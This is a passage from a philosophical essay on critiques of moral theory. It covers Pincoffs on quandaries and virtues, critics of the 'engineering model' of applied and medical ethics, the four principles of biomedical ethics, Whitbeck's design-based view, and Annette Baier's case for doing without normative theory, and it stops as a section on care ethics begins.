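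Still, the campaigner did not get his ideal from Hare's principle, which takes the ideal as given, like the date of the meeting. A philosopher who studied only such principles would have nothing to say about how people acquire ideals or which ones are worth having, and Pincoffs thought these questions were a large part of ethics.

A committed segregationist would find a principle of exactly the same form just as compelling: "Anyone who has made the defence of segregation central to his life ought to attend." If ideals give people reasons merely because they hold them, he has as much reason to go as the campaigner. Pincoffs's partial answer was that some qualities are socially essential, and that people's characters become their own affair only beyond "the minimal needs of society". Fairness is presumably one of the essential qualities. But people who believe that segregation meets their society's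 needs very well would still need an explanation of why it is unfair, and people want a theory of justice for this kind of disagreement.

Ideals have a further limit. Thinking of herself as a free spirit would not release Anna from her promise, and the traffic judge is right to ignore that self-image. The campaigner's ideal gives him an extra duty, which is much easier to accept than an ideal that exempts someone from a duty he shares with everyone else.

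### Orders, commands and conscientiousness

A defender of rules might say that they leave plenty of room for character, and Pincoffs thought this concession helped his case. He distinguished commands, which specify exactly what to do, from orders, which indicate what we should "struggle toward in our own way". A sergeant who shouts "Halt!" gives a command. An officer who tells two lieutenants to hold two bridges until morning gives an order, which the cautious lieutenant may obey by digging in and the bold one by sending out a raiding party. If moral rules resemble orders, people with different characters will follow the same rule in different ways, so character matters even in an ethics based on rules.

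At least one major theorist, Kant, had room for orders as well as commands. He thought that the duty to help others leaves people some latitude about whom to help and how much, whereas the duty not to make lying promises leaves none. Pincoffs could reply that a great deal of moral life takes place within that latitude. Two people may both accept that they should visit a sick neighbour, and both may bring soup, but one makes him laugh while the other is there out of obligation.

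If ethics consists in finding the right rule and following it, the trait that matters most is conscientiousness. Pincoffs accepted that society needs conscientious people, but he thought other qualities were just as important and quandary ethicists had no place for them. This last claim is too strong as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consequentialists define virtues as traits that yield good consequences, while deontologists define them as traits of people who reliably fulfil their duties. A consequentialist can therefore admire patience, cheerfulness, tact and any other trait that tends to make people happier. But the consequentialist makes the value of these traits depend on something other than the traits themselves, and Pincoffs criticized theories for doing this in his later work.

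### *Quandaries and Virtues*

In *Quandaries and Virtues*, Pincoffs (1986) called ethical theories "more threats to moral sanity and balance than instruments for their attainment" because he thought they were by nature reductive. Roughly, a reductive theory takes one kind of moral consideration as basic and treats every other kind either as a version of it or as irrelevant. If Anna abandons her friend for money, people might call her disloyal, greedy, thoughtless or unreliable, each a different criticism. A utilitarian has to translate them all into effects on happiness, and a Kantian has to translate them into a defect in her maxim.

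But reduction is not always a fault. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, and this has not made people worse at noticing that a room is cold. A utilitarian could likewise say that "disloyal" and "greedy" are useful names for different ways of making people unhappy, and go on using both. To answer this, Pincoffs would need to give cases in which reducing these words to unhappiness produces the wrong verdict or omits something that matters to the decision, or show that people who believe a theory become worse judges. The phrase "moral sanity and balance" suggests that he had the second answer in mind, but that is a psychological claim, which would need evidence about people who hold theories.

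Pincoffs also asked how theories that are inconsistent with one another could be "applied" to moral problems. Someone with a moral problem would first have to choose a theory, which may well be harder than solving the problem itself.

The charge of reduction also applies to some of Pincoffs's allies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtue ethicists refuse to define virtue in terms of anything more fundamental and ground other normative notions in it. This is still a reduction, but in the opposite direction. If Pincoffs wanted to avoid it, he had to treat obligations as a part of morality in their own right, and one of the questions in his book was how obligations relate to ideals of virtue.

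Pincoffs proposed that virtues and vices are qualities that can give us reasons to prefer some people and avoid others. Habit alone cannot distinguish virtues from vices, because a liar may lie as habitually as an honest person tells the truth. Different qualities matter in a piano teacher, a business partner and a friend, so the list of such qualities is long and varied, and conscientiousness has no special position on it. One advantage of this account is that we can check it against ordinary life, for instance by reading references or listening to gossip.

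But people often prefer or avoid others for bad reasons. A smuggler looks for accomplices who lie convincingly, and a corrupt employer avoids anyone honest enough to report him. Pincoffs could answer that only good reasons for preferring someone count. He would then have to explain what makes a reason good without assuming that honesty is a virtue and ruthlessness a vice, because his account was meant to establish which qualities are virtues.

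### Louden's criticisms

Louden (1994), in *On Pincoffs's Conception of Ethics*, attributed eight claims to Pincoffs and argued against all of them, though with numerous qualifications. The first three support his preference for an ethics of virtue, and the other five his opposition to ethical theory:

1. The virtues are central to ancient ethics, and modern philosophers changed direction without justification.
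2. Modern ethics is too legalistic, because it treats morality as merely a set of universal rules for action.
3. Modern ethics reduces morality to conscientiousness.
4. Ethical theories are objectionably reductive in numerous ways.
5. They have an individualist bias, which makes them indefensibly abstract.
6. They mistakenly assume that there are moral experts.
7. They lack the power to justify.
8. They are a modern invention, and we should be sceptical of them.

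Louden is right to resist the sweeping contrast between ancient and modern ethics. Half of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* is about virtue, and Mill wanted people to cultivate nobleness of character. Even Rawls, who set out to find a decision procedure in 1951, preferred cases that were not especially hard. The charge of legalism fits a style of teaching and writing common in Pincoffs's day much better than it fits modern ethics as a whole. It is also odd to call ethical theory a modern invention if Aristotle's systematic treatise on the human good counts as a theory. If it does not, Pincoffs would need to specify a narrower meaning of "theory", such as a system of principles that yields verdicts.

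The claim about individualism is harder to judge, since Pincoffs himself left much of each person's character to "his own selective cultivation". He can probably reconcile the two. The campaigner at the school board has his own ideals, but he acquired them in a particular town and quarrel, whereas a theorist may describe a decision-maker without saying who or where he is. Pincoffs can fairly criticize theorists who leave out such facts, though a universal principle can include them.

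Pincoffs's objection to moral experts seems to apply more to his own view than to many of the theories he opposed. Many theorists wanted a code that even a person without virtue could apply correctly, which would reduce the need for experts once somebody had written it. Pincoffs relied on people with a good upbringing and experience of life, who look more like experts. His case is stronger against philosophers who offer to apply theories for other people.

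Pincoffs's points about the "we", the school board and the neglect of character do not show that theories cannot justify anything. That claim goes well beyond the critique of quandary ethics, and a critic needs an argument about justification itself to establish it.

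## The attack on applied ethics as engineering, 1979 to 1990

Pincoffs's suspicion of moral experts applied to actual practice, because American hospitals and public bodies had begun to ask philosophers for advice. *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics* describes how this began. Machines could now keep patients alive who might never wake up, and doctors wanted to know whether they could "pull the plug". Other life-saving machines were in short supply. The public had also learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. A national commission then drew up guidelines for research on human subjects, and the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Stephen Toulmin played leading parts in writing its report. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court, ruling on the case of a young woman on a ventilator, suggested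 that hospitals consult ethics committees.

Applied ethics was still a small field, but it already had critics. Arthur Caplan, a philosopher at the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, first taught the subject to medical students in 1981. He recalled in *Bioethics Grows Up* (2008) that there were hardly any textbooks and that most medical journals were wary of printing anything on ethics. His *Mechanics on Duty* (1982) opens with a remark attributed to a former prime minister of Israel, that her country would not be a proper state until it had organized crime, prostitution and corruption. Caplan thought applied ethics was maturing in much the same way, since it had begun to attract exposés and debunkings.

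### Theory, facts, verdict

Some of the debunking was his own. In "Ethical Engineers Need Not Apply" (1980) and a 1983 article in the journal *Ethics*, Caplan attacked what he called the engineering model of applied ethics. An engineer who wants to know whether a beam will hold takes the laws of mechanics, adds the measurements and calculates. On the engineering model, a moral expert does something similar:

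1. Choose a moral theory.
2. Add the facts of the case.
3. Derive the verdict.

The engineering model assumes that some people know more ethics than others and that they apply this knowledge by deduction, without adding values of their own. Textbooks encouraged this picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* (2010), the leading ones covered utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and their rivals before any medical problem. Some practitioners were also very confident. An article republished by the Catholic Education Resource Center quotes a hospital ethicist who compared himself to a foot specialist consulted by a cardiologist, and thought that quandaries beyond a doctor's grasp would seem obvious to a philosopher.

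Suppose a woman of forty is bleeding badly from an ulcer. She is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses the transfusion that would probably save her life, because she believes God forbids her to accept blood. Her doctors consider her competent and ask a philosopher whether they must respect her refusal.

The philosopher first needs a theory. A utilitarian who judges single acts might weigh her distress against the decades she could still live and her children's need for her, and favour transfusing her by force. A utilitarian who judges rules might object that patients will avoid hospitals if doctors can override their refusals. A Kantian would probably object to treating her as a thing to be repaired, but Kant also believed in a duty to preserve one's own life, so the Kantian has to decide whether refusing blood violates that duty. None of these theories contains a reason for choosing it that supporters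 of the others would accept.

Adding the facts is also harder than it looks. A laboratory can measure how much haemoglobin the woman has left, but to call her competent, the doctors must decide how well a person needs to understand a risk before others should let her take it, which is already a moral question. She also believes that a transfusion would damage her standing with God. The utilitarian has to count her fear, but it is unclear whether he must also count the damage, which he may not believe in.

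Suppose the philosopher settles all this and concludes that the doctors should respect her autonomy. The doctors still can't work out from the word "autonomy" whether to accept what she said in front of her husband or ask her again alone, or how hard they may try to persuade her.

Someone also has to formulate the question before the procedure can start. In 1963 a Washington hospital asked Judge J. Skelly Wright to authorize a transfusion for Jesse Jones, a twenty-five-year-old Jehovah's Witness with a baby. She had lost about two thirds of her blood. Wright went to the hospital and asked her whether she would oppose the transfusion if the court allowed it. As far as he could make out, she answered that it would not then be her responsibility. He doubted that she was fit to decide, and he signed the order. An expert who had heard only that a patient was refusing blood would have missed the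 difference between receiving it and consenting to it.

The engineering model may still produce an acceptable answer. American courts and hospitals now generally let a competent adult refuse a blood transfusion, and both a Kantian and a utilitarian can defend that policy. But most of the difficult thinking in the woman's case happens outside the deduction, and a person can be very good at deduction without being good at the rest.

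### What the critics said about experts

Cheryl Noble, a practising attorney who had trained in philosophy, published a first version of her attack on applied ethics in 1980. In "Ethics and Experts" (1982), published in the Hastings Center's journal, she accused philosophers of replacing moral wisdom with technical expertise. She had already criticized moral theory itself in "Normative Ethical Theories".

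Caplan and Noble both objected that institutions usually define a problem before giving it to an expert. A hospital may ask which of two patients should have the last bed in intensive care. It is less likely to ask why it has so few beds, or whether it should have spent the money for its new lobby on nurses. A philosopher who answers only the first question may give very good reasons for choosing one patient but unintentionally make the shortage seem unavoidable. Caplan therefore wanted ethicists to be skilled in diagnosing and classifying moral problems, which they cannot learn from any theory.

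Rival theories also give conflicting answers. A utilitarian and a Kantian may advise different things about the bleeding woman, so a hospital administrator could get the answer he wanted by choosing his philosopher. MacIntyre observed in *What Has Ethics to Learn from Medical Ethics?* that many philosophers and some physicians had taken moral philosophy to be a sound base for medical ethics. But the academic consensus he described was about which texts to read and which issues were central, and people can agree on those without agreeing on the answers. Defenders of theory rightly point out that nearly all theories condemn slavery, but hospitals need advice on questions whose answers are less obvious.

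Noble's charge about wisdom concerns authority. Someone who can find the invalid step in an argument may be a poor judge of when a dying man has had enough treatment, and a clever arguer can defend either side. Peter Singer had taken the opposite view in "Moral Experts" (1972), arguing that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather information and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. This is plausible if most moral mistakes come from muddled reasoning, but much less so if they mostly come from failing to notice things, as Murdoch and McDowell would have expected, because studying logic does little to make a person more attentive.

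### Clarifying without deriving

Four people answered Noble in the same issue. Singer wrote *Ethics and Experts. 1. How do we decide?* (1982), and the others were the philosophers Beauchamp and Daniel Wikler and the physician Jerry Avorn. Between them they defended the contribution philosophers can make to moral debate and public life.

One such contribution does not depend on the engineering model. A philosopher can help the bleeding woman's doctors distinguish an incompetent decision from one they merely find unreasonable. She can ask whether they would force an operation on a patient who refused it out of fear, and if not, why a religious refusal should count for less. She can do both without deriving a verdict. Terrence Ackerman accepted Caplan's criticisms and gave the ethicist roughly this job, according to *Effective health care ethics consultant by Terrence Ackerman* (2013). The ethicist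 clarifies the values at stake, supplies information, identifies alternatives and compares their moral consequences. But she also makes recommendations, and doctors may reasonably ask why hers should carry special weight. Jonathan Moreno later added a virtue to the consultant's qualifications, the strength of will not to take the easy way out.

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defends a related division of labour. Philosophers can show the strengths and weaknesses of a moral view and leave people to disagree about how much weight each deserves. In this role, philosophers claim far less authority than they do under the engineering model, although someone still has to decide which weaknesses to mention.

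Theorists have a better argument when the decision is public. A nurse may act on her own sense of what a patient needs, but a commission can hardly justify its decision by saying that its members saw the right answer. *Moral Epistemology* argues that some convictions may properly guide a person's own conduct but are a bad basis for official acts, because officials act in the name of people with very different beliefs. Aoudjit goes further and claims that there are reasons only where there are rules.

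The step from public reasons to moral theory seems too quick. "She understood the danger and refused" is a reason, and people can assess it before anyone has written a rule. A hospital that gives this reason must treat the next patient consistently, which may eventually require a policy, but it can write one without settling whether Kant or Mill was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of national commissions soon discover they cannot reach consensus on the basis of theory alone. The need for public reasons is therefore a good argument for stated rules but a weaker one for moral theories.

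### Four principles

Beauchamp and James Childress looked for something between a full theory and unaided judgment. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) rests on four principles:

- respect for autonomy, which means letting people make decisions according to their own plans for their lives;
- nonmaleficence, or not doing harm;
- beneficence, or promoting people's good;
- justice, or treating people fairly.

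*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* explains that Beauchamp and Childress came to present their principles as the most general norms of "common morality", so doctors can use them without first choosing between Kant and Mill. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another that matters more in the circumstances, an idea from Ross.

In the transfusion case, the principles do conflict. Autonomy supports the woman's refusal, and beneficence supports saving her. Nonmaleficence could support either, depending on whether the worse harm is death or what she regards as a grave sin. Justice has little bearing unless blood is scarce. The principles let everyone at the bedside describe the disagreement in the same terms, but they do not resolve it.

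Critics who favored theory thought this was fatal. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert complained that the principles were "merely names" for collections of considerations (quoted in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*) and needed an overarching theory to connect them. Aoudjit likewise argues that people need theory to settle which principle has priority and what counts as harm. Sidgwick had made a similar argument much earlier, recommending utilitarianism partly because it could resolve conflicts between common-sense duties, such as keeping a promise and rescuing a stranger.

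A theory would rank the principles, but the doctors would have to agree on the theory, and the principles appealed to them because they could not agree on one. Judges weigh conflicting precedents every day without a complete theory of law. The complaint shows that the four principles are not a decision procedure, but they may still be a useful checklist, since a team that goes through them might notice that nobody has asked the patient what she wants. Toulmin preferred to reason from paradigm cases instead of general principles.

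### What engineers do

The work of Caroline Whitbeck, a philosopher who taught engineering ethics and developed her view mainly in the 1990s, suggests that the comparison with engineering is unfair to engineers. Engineers must design a bridge before they can calculate whether its beams will hold.

Whitbeck's *Investigating Professional Responsibility* (2004) examines a method Childress gave for analysing cases. The user describes "all the facts" and the relevant values, identifies the main conflict between those values, and must then "determine possible courses of action" before choosing and defending one. Whitbeck approved of his advice to protect as many of the values as possible. But the method assumes that somebody has already formulated the problem, and it does not explain where the possible courses of action come from. Whitbeck thought applied ethicists tended to treat moral problems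 as multiple-choice questions.

Whitbeck's *Teaching Ethics to Scientists and Engineers* gives two versions of one problem. In the first, an engineer must either report a safety problem to the media and lose her job, or stay silent and keep it. In the second, she suspects that cold weather affects the gaskets in her vehicle and has to work out what to do. She might run a test, look up earlier failures, or find out who in the company can delay a launch. The second version is harder to debate in class but much closer to what engineers face. Whitbeck thought that moral problems, like design problems, rarely have a single correct solution, although some solutions are better than others and some are plainly wrong. A good solution satisfies several constraints, including unstated ones such as not violating anyone's rights.

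The bleeding woman's doctors can take this approach by operating early, replacing the lost fluid with saline, or finding a surgeon used to working without transfusions. Some Witnesses will accept their own blood back from a machine that keeps it in a continuous circuit with the body, so the doctors should also ask her about that. If one of these measures works, she lives and nobody has overridden her refusal. A philosopher's ranking of autonomy against beneficence would not have helped the doctors find it.

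In *The Moral Designer*, a review of Whitbeck's book on engineering ethics, van Amerongen (2004) objects that Whitbeck's approach avoids the moral question. In one of Whitbeck's examples, one road junction has a few fatal accidents, another has many minor ones, and there is only enough money to improve one of them. Whitbeck suggests putting cheaper signs at both. Van Amerongen agrees that this may be the best thing to do, but points out that it does not show how to weigh deaths against minor injuries. Van Amerongen also asks where the constraints get their authority. Whitbeck considers informed consent better than the standards doctors followed before it, but van Amerongen thinks Whitbeck cannot explain why, because Whitbeck derives moral norms from the experience of communities and professions.

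Whitbeck can fairly answer that a planner with two junctions to fix does not need a general exchange rate between deaths and broken arms. But sometimes the constraints cannot all be met. If the woman is still bleeding after the doctors have tried everything she will accept, they must either give her blood against her will or let her die, and they need a reason for either choice.

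## Baier on doing without normative theory, 1985

A doctor who must either override a patient's refusal or let her die needs a reason for the choice. Annette Baier thought people could have good reasons of this kind without deriving them from a normative theory. Baier was a New Zealander who taught at the University of Pittsburgh and devoted much of her career to Hume. She argued this in two adjacent essays in *Postures of the Mind* (1985), "Theory and Reflective Practices" and "Doing Without Moral Theory?".

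Baier defined a normative theory as a system of moral principles in which the less general ones follow from the more general. She gives this definition in the second essay, which a blog post of the same name, *Doing Without Moral Theory?* (2006), summarizes and quotes. A utilitarian has such a system if he derives a rule about promises from the greatest happiness principle, and his verdict on Anna's Saturday from that rule. Ross's list of independent duties doesn't fit the definition, because no duty on the list follows from another. A psychologist's explanation of why people keep promises doesn't fit either, because it contains no moral principles. Baier therefore rejected much less than the word "anti-theory" suggests. As Hämäläinen points out, philosophers who give up normative theory often do substantial theoretical work of other kinds.

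### Reformers and play-ideologists

According to Baier, neither Aristotle nor Hume had a normative theory, and both presumed that their readers largely agreed about what was good and bad. Aristotle said his lectures on ethics were for people who already had good habits, and Hume often appealed to what "men of sense" approve. There was less agreement than they presumed, since ministers of the Church of Scotland tried to have Hume censured in the 1750s, but Baier's point is that they presumed it.

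Jeremy Bentham and Mill no longer took agreement for granted, and they argued openly for one side. As a member of Parliament, Mill tried in 1867 to amend a bill to let women vote, and two years later he published *The Subjection of Women*. Recent theorists also presume disagreement, but Baier thought that most of them saw themselves as above it. She described them as working in the "intellectual construction business", where each tries to outdo his competitors with a theory that rationalizes the moral opinions of some group or, in the limiting case, only his own.

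Baier called the result "play-ideology". She didn't object to ideology in a good cause, and she admired Mill for using his intellectual gifts as a weapon. She objected to philosophers who construct ideologies as a professional game, and to those who have a cause but present themselves as neutral. Suppose a philosopher builds a theory of property on which high taxes are theft. If he wants lower taxes, his readers should know that, because they will then look harder at who would benefit. If he doesn't care about taxes, he is making a game of a debate that other people take seriously.

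Richard Rorty drew a similar picture in "Why can't a man be more like a woman", his review of one of Baier's later books in the London Review of Books. He compared many American moral philosophers to judges who reinterpret statutes to make them consistent with one another and with changes in public opinion. The comparison is useful partly because it is inexact, since judges get their authority from the state that appointed them and nobody has appointed the philosophers.

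The charge does not fit everyone. Singer used utilitarian arguments to campaign against factory farming and for famine relief, and he is as much a reformer as Mill was. Baier wrote only that there were very few such theorists, so she can allow for him. A harder objection for her is that a theorist's motives have no bearing on whether his theory is true. Many mathematicians treat their work as a game, and their theorems are no less true. But anyone can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, whereas theorists usually test a moral theory against moral opinions, and someone has to choose whose opinions to use. Rawls's competent judges are a careful attempt to make that choice fairly. Baier could still say that the choice is itself a moral one, and that a theorist who makes it is already taking part in the dispute.

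### What would a normative theory add?

Baier agreed that people need scientific, psychological, political and economic theories to act well, because they have to know what sort of world they are acting in. Her main question was whether they also need theories "to tell us what to do".

A woman might have to decide whether to move her father, who has dementia and lives alone, into a nursing home. She can learn from doctors how the illness is likely to develop, and from psychological research how old people cope with moving. She knows what a nursing home costs, how much her father values his independence, and that her brother does most of the visiting. It is not obvious what she would gain from the greatest happiness principle. If it supports the decision she was going to make, she will do the same thing anyway. If it doesn't, she has to decide whether to trust it, and for that she has only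 the judgment she was already using.

Baier can accept a theorist's objection that facts alone don't determine what anyone should do. Hume himself complained that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. But the woman already loves her father and would be ashamed to exploit her brother, so she doesn't start from facts alone. These concerns guide her deliberation without amounting to a theory.

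But people's concerns can leave out things that matter. The woman may have given no weight to her brother's time, and applying a principle that counts everyone equally would expose the mistake. A conversation with her brother would probably expose it sooner, but some of those affected by a decision cannot speak up, such as battery hens and people who will be born in two hundred years. General principles have arguably been especially useful for protecting such beings. Baier thought that philosophers could deal with these subjects too without a normative theory, and she discussed animals and policies on risk to human life in the same book.

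She also concluded that moral philosophers can either describe how people justify, criticize, protest and change their minds, which is a kind of anthropology, or join in. She saw no room for a moral theory "more philosophical and less committed than moral deliberation". On this view, a philosopher who advises the woman about her father shares some responsibility for what happens to him.

### "Thou shalt not kill"

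Theorists might answer that they supply the rules from which deliberation starts, but Baier thought such rules have little content apart from the institutions around them. Her example, from elsewhere in *Postures of the Mind*, is "Thou shalt not kill". Clarke quotes the passage in *Anti–theory in Ethics* (1987; Arabic translation 2024) and uses it in his own argument.

Baier compares the commandment against killing with the one about a neighbour's wife. Nobody could break the second in a society without marriage, and what counts as breaking it depends on the rights that marriage confers. The ban on killing likewise forbids nothing definite without laws and customs that settle which killings it covers. People who accept it may still allow a soldier to shoot an enemy, a woman to kill a man who is trying to strangle her, or a state to hang a murderer, and many of them accept killing cattle for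 food.

Baier concludes that anyone who defends such rules must either treat them as purely formal, in which case they do not yet forbid or permit anything, or give them a definite content, in which case he is also committed to the institutions that supply it. For example, in 1844 a Florida court had a sea captain, Jonathan Walker, branded on the hand with "SS", for "slave stealer", because he had tried to help seven men escape from slavery. Walker's act broke the rule "Thou shalt not steal" only because Florida law counted those men as property.

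A theorist could try to write the missing conditions into the rule, for instance by forbidding the intentional killing of innocent people. This deals with the strangler, the murderer and the cow. But whether a conscript or a worker in a shell factory is innocent depends on the laws of war, which have changed a good deal. Baier's argument shows that people who agree on the rule may still disagree about whom it protects. It does not show that Anscombe was wrong to think such a rule holds without exception.

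The argument works less well against utilitarianism. In ancient Greece parents could abandon an unwanted baby to die. Someone who condemns that practice wants a standard that does not get its content from Greek custom, and the utilitarian has one, because a baby can suffer whether or not the law allows parents to abandon it. Baier could reply that much of what makes people happy or miserable depends on their institutions, as the misery of being jilted depends on courtship. That is true, but the greatest happiness principle still has content even if what it recommends varies with a society's institutions.

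### Gentleness

Baier also argued, using gentleness as an example, that nobody can write a rule in advance for what gentle treatment will be, because being gentle consists in responding to how the other person reacts.

Suppose a father is teaching his frightened daughter to float. He puts a hand under her back, and she stiffens, so he stops talking and waits. When she breathes out, he lowers his hand an inch. If she had laughed instead, splashing her might have been the gentle response. "Speak softly and go slowly" is decent advice, but some people find a soft voice patronizing, and pulling a plaster off slowly often hurts more. "Respond suitably to her responses" covers every case, but it is too general for the father to use.

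This differs from McDowell's claim that a case will eventually arise that a code's author did not foresee. Even if the father could foresee every case, he could not choose the whole lesson beforehand, because what he should do in the third minute depends on what his daughter does in the second.

Someone can be responsive and still follow rules, however. A thermostat responds to the temperature by following a rule, and a chess player could in principle write down a reply to every possible move. The father could have a similar plan: if she stiffens, wait; if she laughs, splash. Baier's best answer is probably that the plan leaves the difficult part to the father. He has to see whether his daughter has stiffened from fear, cold or embarrassment, and the plan works only if he already notices the things a gentle person notices. Also, if he kept consulting the plan, he would be paying attention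 to it instead of to her. Mrs Solness, who was hospitable out of duty, had a similar fault.

The example counts against theorists who equate having a virtue with obeying a rule, but not against consequentialists, who can value gentleness for its effects, as they do patience or tact.

### What courses in rival theories do to students

Baier also worried about how studying normative theories affects students. In the standard undergraduate course in applied ethics, the teacher introduces several theories and shows how their conclusions differ. "Theory and Reflective Practices" compares this to a course in comparative religion, whose usual effect is "loss of faith in any of the alternatives presented". Students learn that whatever they do in a difficult situation will be right under one theory and wrong under another. Baier feared that they would then turn from morality to self-interest or convenience,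 so that teachers trying to make students more reflective might destroy whatever conscience the students had.

An ethics teacher who admires Baier, writing in *Anything Goes* (2005), finds this "excessively dramatic" and doubts that an introductory course, however bad, could do so much harm. Many students are already relativists when they arrive. The teacher thinks their main trouble is a lack of faith in argument, which they know mostly from politicians. It is therefore a mistake, in the teacher's view, to give them the impression that every position can be defended, and better to show them an argument that establishes something. The teacher's favourite is Judith Jarvis Thomson's demonstration that a right to life does not automatically include a right to whatever one needs to live, which a student can learn from without changing her mind about abortion.

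Neither Baier nor the teacher offers evidence about what happens to students after such courses. But the teacher's remedy concedes part of Baier's complaint, because it involves fewer surveys of rival theories. Thomson's argument also relies mainly on comparing cases and doesn't derive its conclusion from a system of principles. Baier's worry bears on whether normative theories are useful guides to life, which is one of their authors' claims, but not on whether any of them is true.

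### Learning from the nonphilosophers

Baier recommended Hume's way of working in place of normative theory. Hume offered a "mental geography", a map of human feelings and habits that other people could check and improve. He had been a merchant's clerk, a general's secretary, a diplomat and a historian, and he knew some law. Baier wrote that Hume "directs the philosopher to learn from the nonphilosophers before presuming to advise them". She wanted moral philosophers to learn what actual morality is from anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists, and to learn from historians how it has changed. She also wanted them to "read novels to see how it might change again", a remark that Hämäläinen quotes.

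A philosopher might learn from the history of moneylending, for example. For centuries the Church taught that charging interest on a loan was a sin. Many borrowers were poor people in trouble, and lenders who charged interest profited from their misfortune. As merchants increasingly borrowed to finance trade, theologians accepted more and more grounds for charging it. Someone who knows this can ask whether the old reason still applies to a payday loan, even if it doesn't apply to a company's bonds. She then has a moral argument about lending that she did not derive from a principle about maximizing happiness or treating people as ends.

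In the encyclopedia entry *Baier, Annette (1929–)* (2005), Karen Jones explains what Baier meant by reflection. Reflection starts from custom and tradition, since people have nowhere else to start. People should keep the habits and beliefs that survive scrutiny and abandon the rest. A community does the scrutinizing, and its members bring many points of view and use sympathy and other feelings as well as intellect. They can also turn these capacities on themselves, for example by asking whether they sympathize too readily with people who resemble them.

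Readers of novels may need more guidance than Baier suggests. Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, agrees that novels teach people to notice things. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie Verver closes her eyes to avoid seeing her husband's distress too clearly, and a reader can learn from her that love sometimes requires us not to look. But Nussbaum thinks novels complement ethical theory, which helps people read them critically. *Gone with the Wind*, for instance, presents slavery as fairly benign. Baier could reply that historians are the right people to correct this. They can establish what slavery was like, but the reader must also think that the suffering of slaves matters as much as Scarlett O'Hara's disappointments.

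### Did Hume have a normative theory?

Hume seems to have had a general principle after all. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he concluded that personal merit consists entirely in mental qualities that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. He then classed celibacy, fasting, solitude and the other "monkish virtues" as vices because he thought they did nobody any good, which looks very much like a derivation from that principle. Swanton (2009), in *Reply to Baier*, treats virtue ethics as a genus of moral theory and Aristotle's version as only one species, which leaves room for Hume in another.

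Baier could accept Swanton's classification, because a theory of virtue need not be a system of derived principles. Her best answer about the monks is that Hume began with the qualities people already approve of and looked for what these have in common. He said that sensible people everywhere rejected the monkish virtues, and his formula was meant to explain why. If sensible people had turned out to admire fasting, he would have had to change the formula. But a monk admires fasting and doesn't think himself foolish. To tell him he is mistaken, Hume has to say that superstition has spoiled his judgment, which goes beyond observing the monk to criticizing him.

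Hume's account of property supports Baier better. He thought that everyone has an interest in stable possession, but he suspected that the imagination mostly settles the particular rules of ownership. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* he describes two Greek colonies that each send a messenger to claim an abandoned city. The slower messenger, seeing that he is losing, throws his spear, which sticks in the gate before his rival arrives. Hume thought that nobody could decide who owned the city, because the question depends on the imagination, which has no exact standard for such a case. So he held a general view about why people need property without supposing that the detailed rules could be deduced from it.

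If, as Baier's own history suggests, Hume could do without a normative theory because he presumed agreement, people who live with deep disagreement may need one. Her best reply is that normative theories have not reduced the disagreement. If the daughter and her brother appeal to theories to decide about a nursing home, they may end up disagreeing about utilitarianism as well. They have a better chance of settling the matter if they find out that he is exhausted and she feels guilty. This reply is persuasive about families, but strangers who disagree about abortion may understand each other's motives perfectly and still need to decide what the law should be.

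### Can reflection avoid general standards?

In *Civilizing Practices* (1984), reprinted in the 1985 book, Baier criticized MacIntyre for neglecting how a practice distributes power. In later work she asked whether people could keep up a habit after thinking hard about its sources and drawbacks, and whether the habit could survive being applied to itself. These concerns all apply to a family custom in Laura Esquivel's novel *Like Water for Chocolate* (1989), which forbids the youngest daughter, Tita, to marry because she must look after her mother until her mother dies. The custom fails the last test, as Tita sees when she wonders who will look after her in old age, since she will have no children to do it.

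By 1994 Baier was asking for a morality whose "account books should be open to scrutiny", with no unpaid debts, and she applied this test especially to the unacknowledged work of women. These are general standards that Baier used to judge one practice after another, and failing them makes a custom worse.

Baier's best answer is that she proposed to do without a system that derives less general standards from more general ones, not without general standards altogether. Nobody deduces the other questions from the one about account books, and a community could revise any of them if it led to absurd results. Adrian Piper, in *Baier's Hume*, describes Baier's ideals as achievable practical goals, in contrast to abstract standards for assigning praise and blame. Public decisions may need no more system than this. Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, argue that officials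 have to decide the cases that arise, consistently with earlier ones and in terms their community understands. Even the United States Supreme Court does not have to decide every conceivable case or satisfy every conceivable critic.

This answer brings Baier closer to Rawls than she might have liked, because wide reflective equilibrium also allows people to revise any principle. They still differ over who should reflect and what the reflection should produce. Rawls wanted principles of justice, whereas Baier wanted a community to be able to accept its own habits after reflecting on them with all its feelings and its knowledge of history.

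Tita's mother knows what her daughter loses by the custom, yet she can live with it and enforces it. Baier would say that a proper survey has to include Tita, and that the mother lacks sympathy. A Kantian will reply that the demand to include Tita is already a principle of equal respect, and that it applies to the mother whether or not she feels any sympathy. Baier could answer that a Kantian argument is unlikely to persuade a mother who is unmoved by her own daughter. This is probably true, but the Kantian wanted to show that the mother is wrong, which is possible even if she is never persuaded.

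## Care ethics and the case against moral theory, 1982 to 1995

Caring for an ageing parent is one of the hardest things many people ever do, yet moral philosophers wrote little about it before the 1980s. Care ethics starts from work of this kind. Its supporters give relationships, dependence and attention to particular people the place that other philosophers had given to rights and impartial rules. Many of them shared Annette Baier's doubts about moral theory, but the movement grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's criticism of Lawrence Kohlberg's test of moral development.

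### Scoring the Heinz case

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, wanted to measure how moral reasoning matures. He gave people invented dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay later. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

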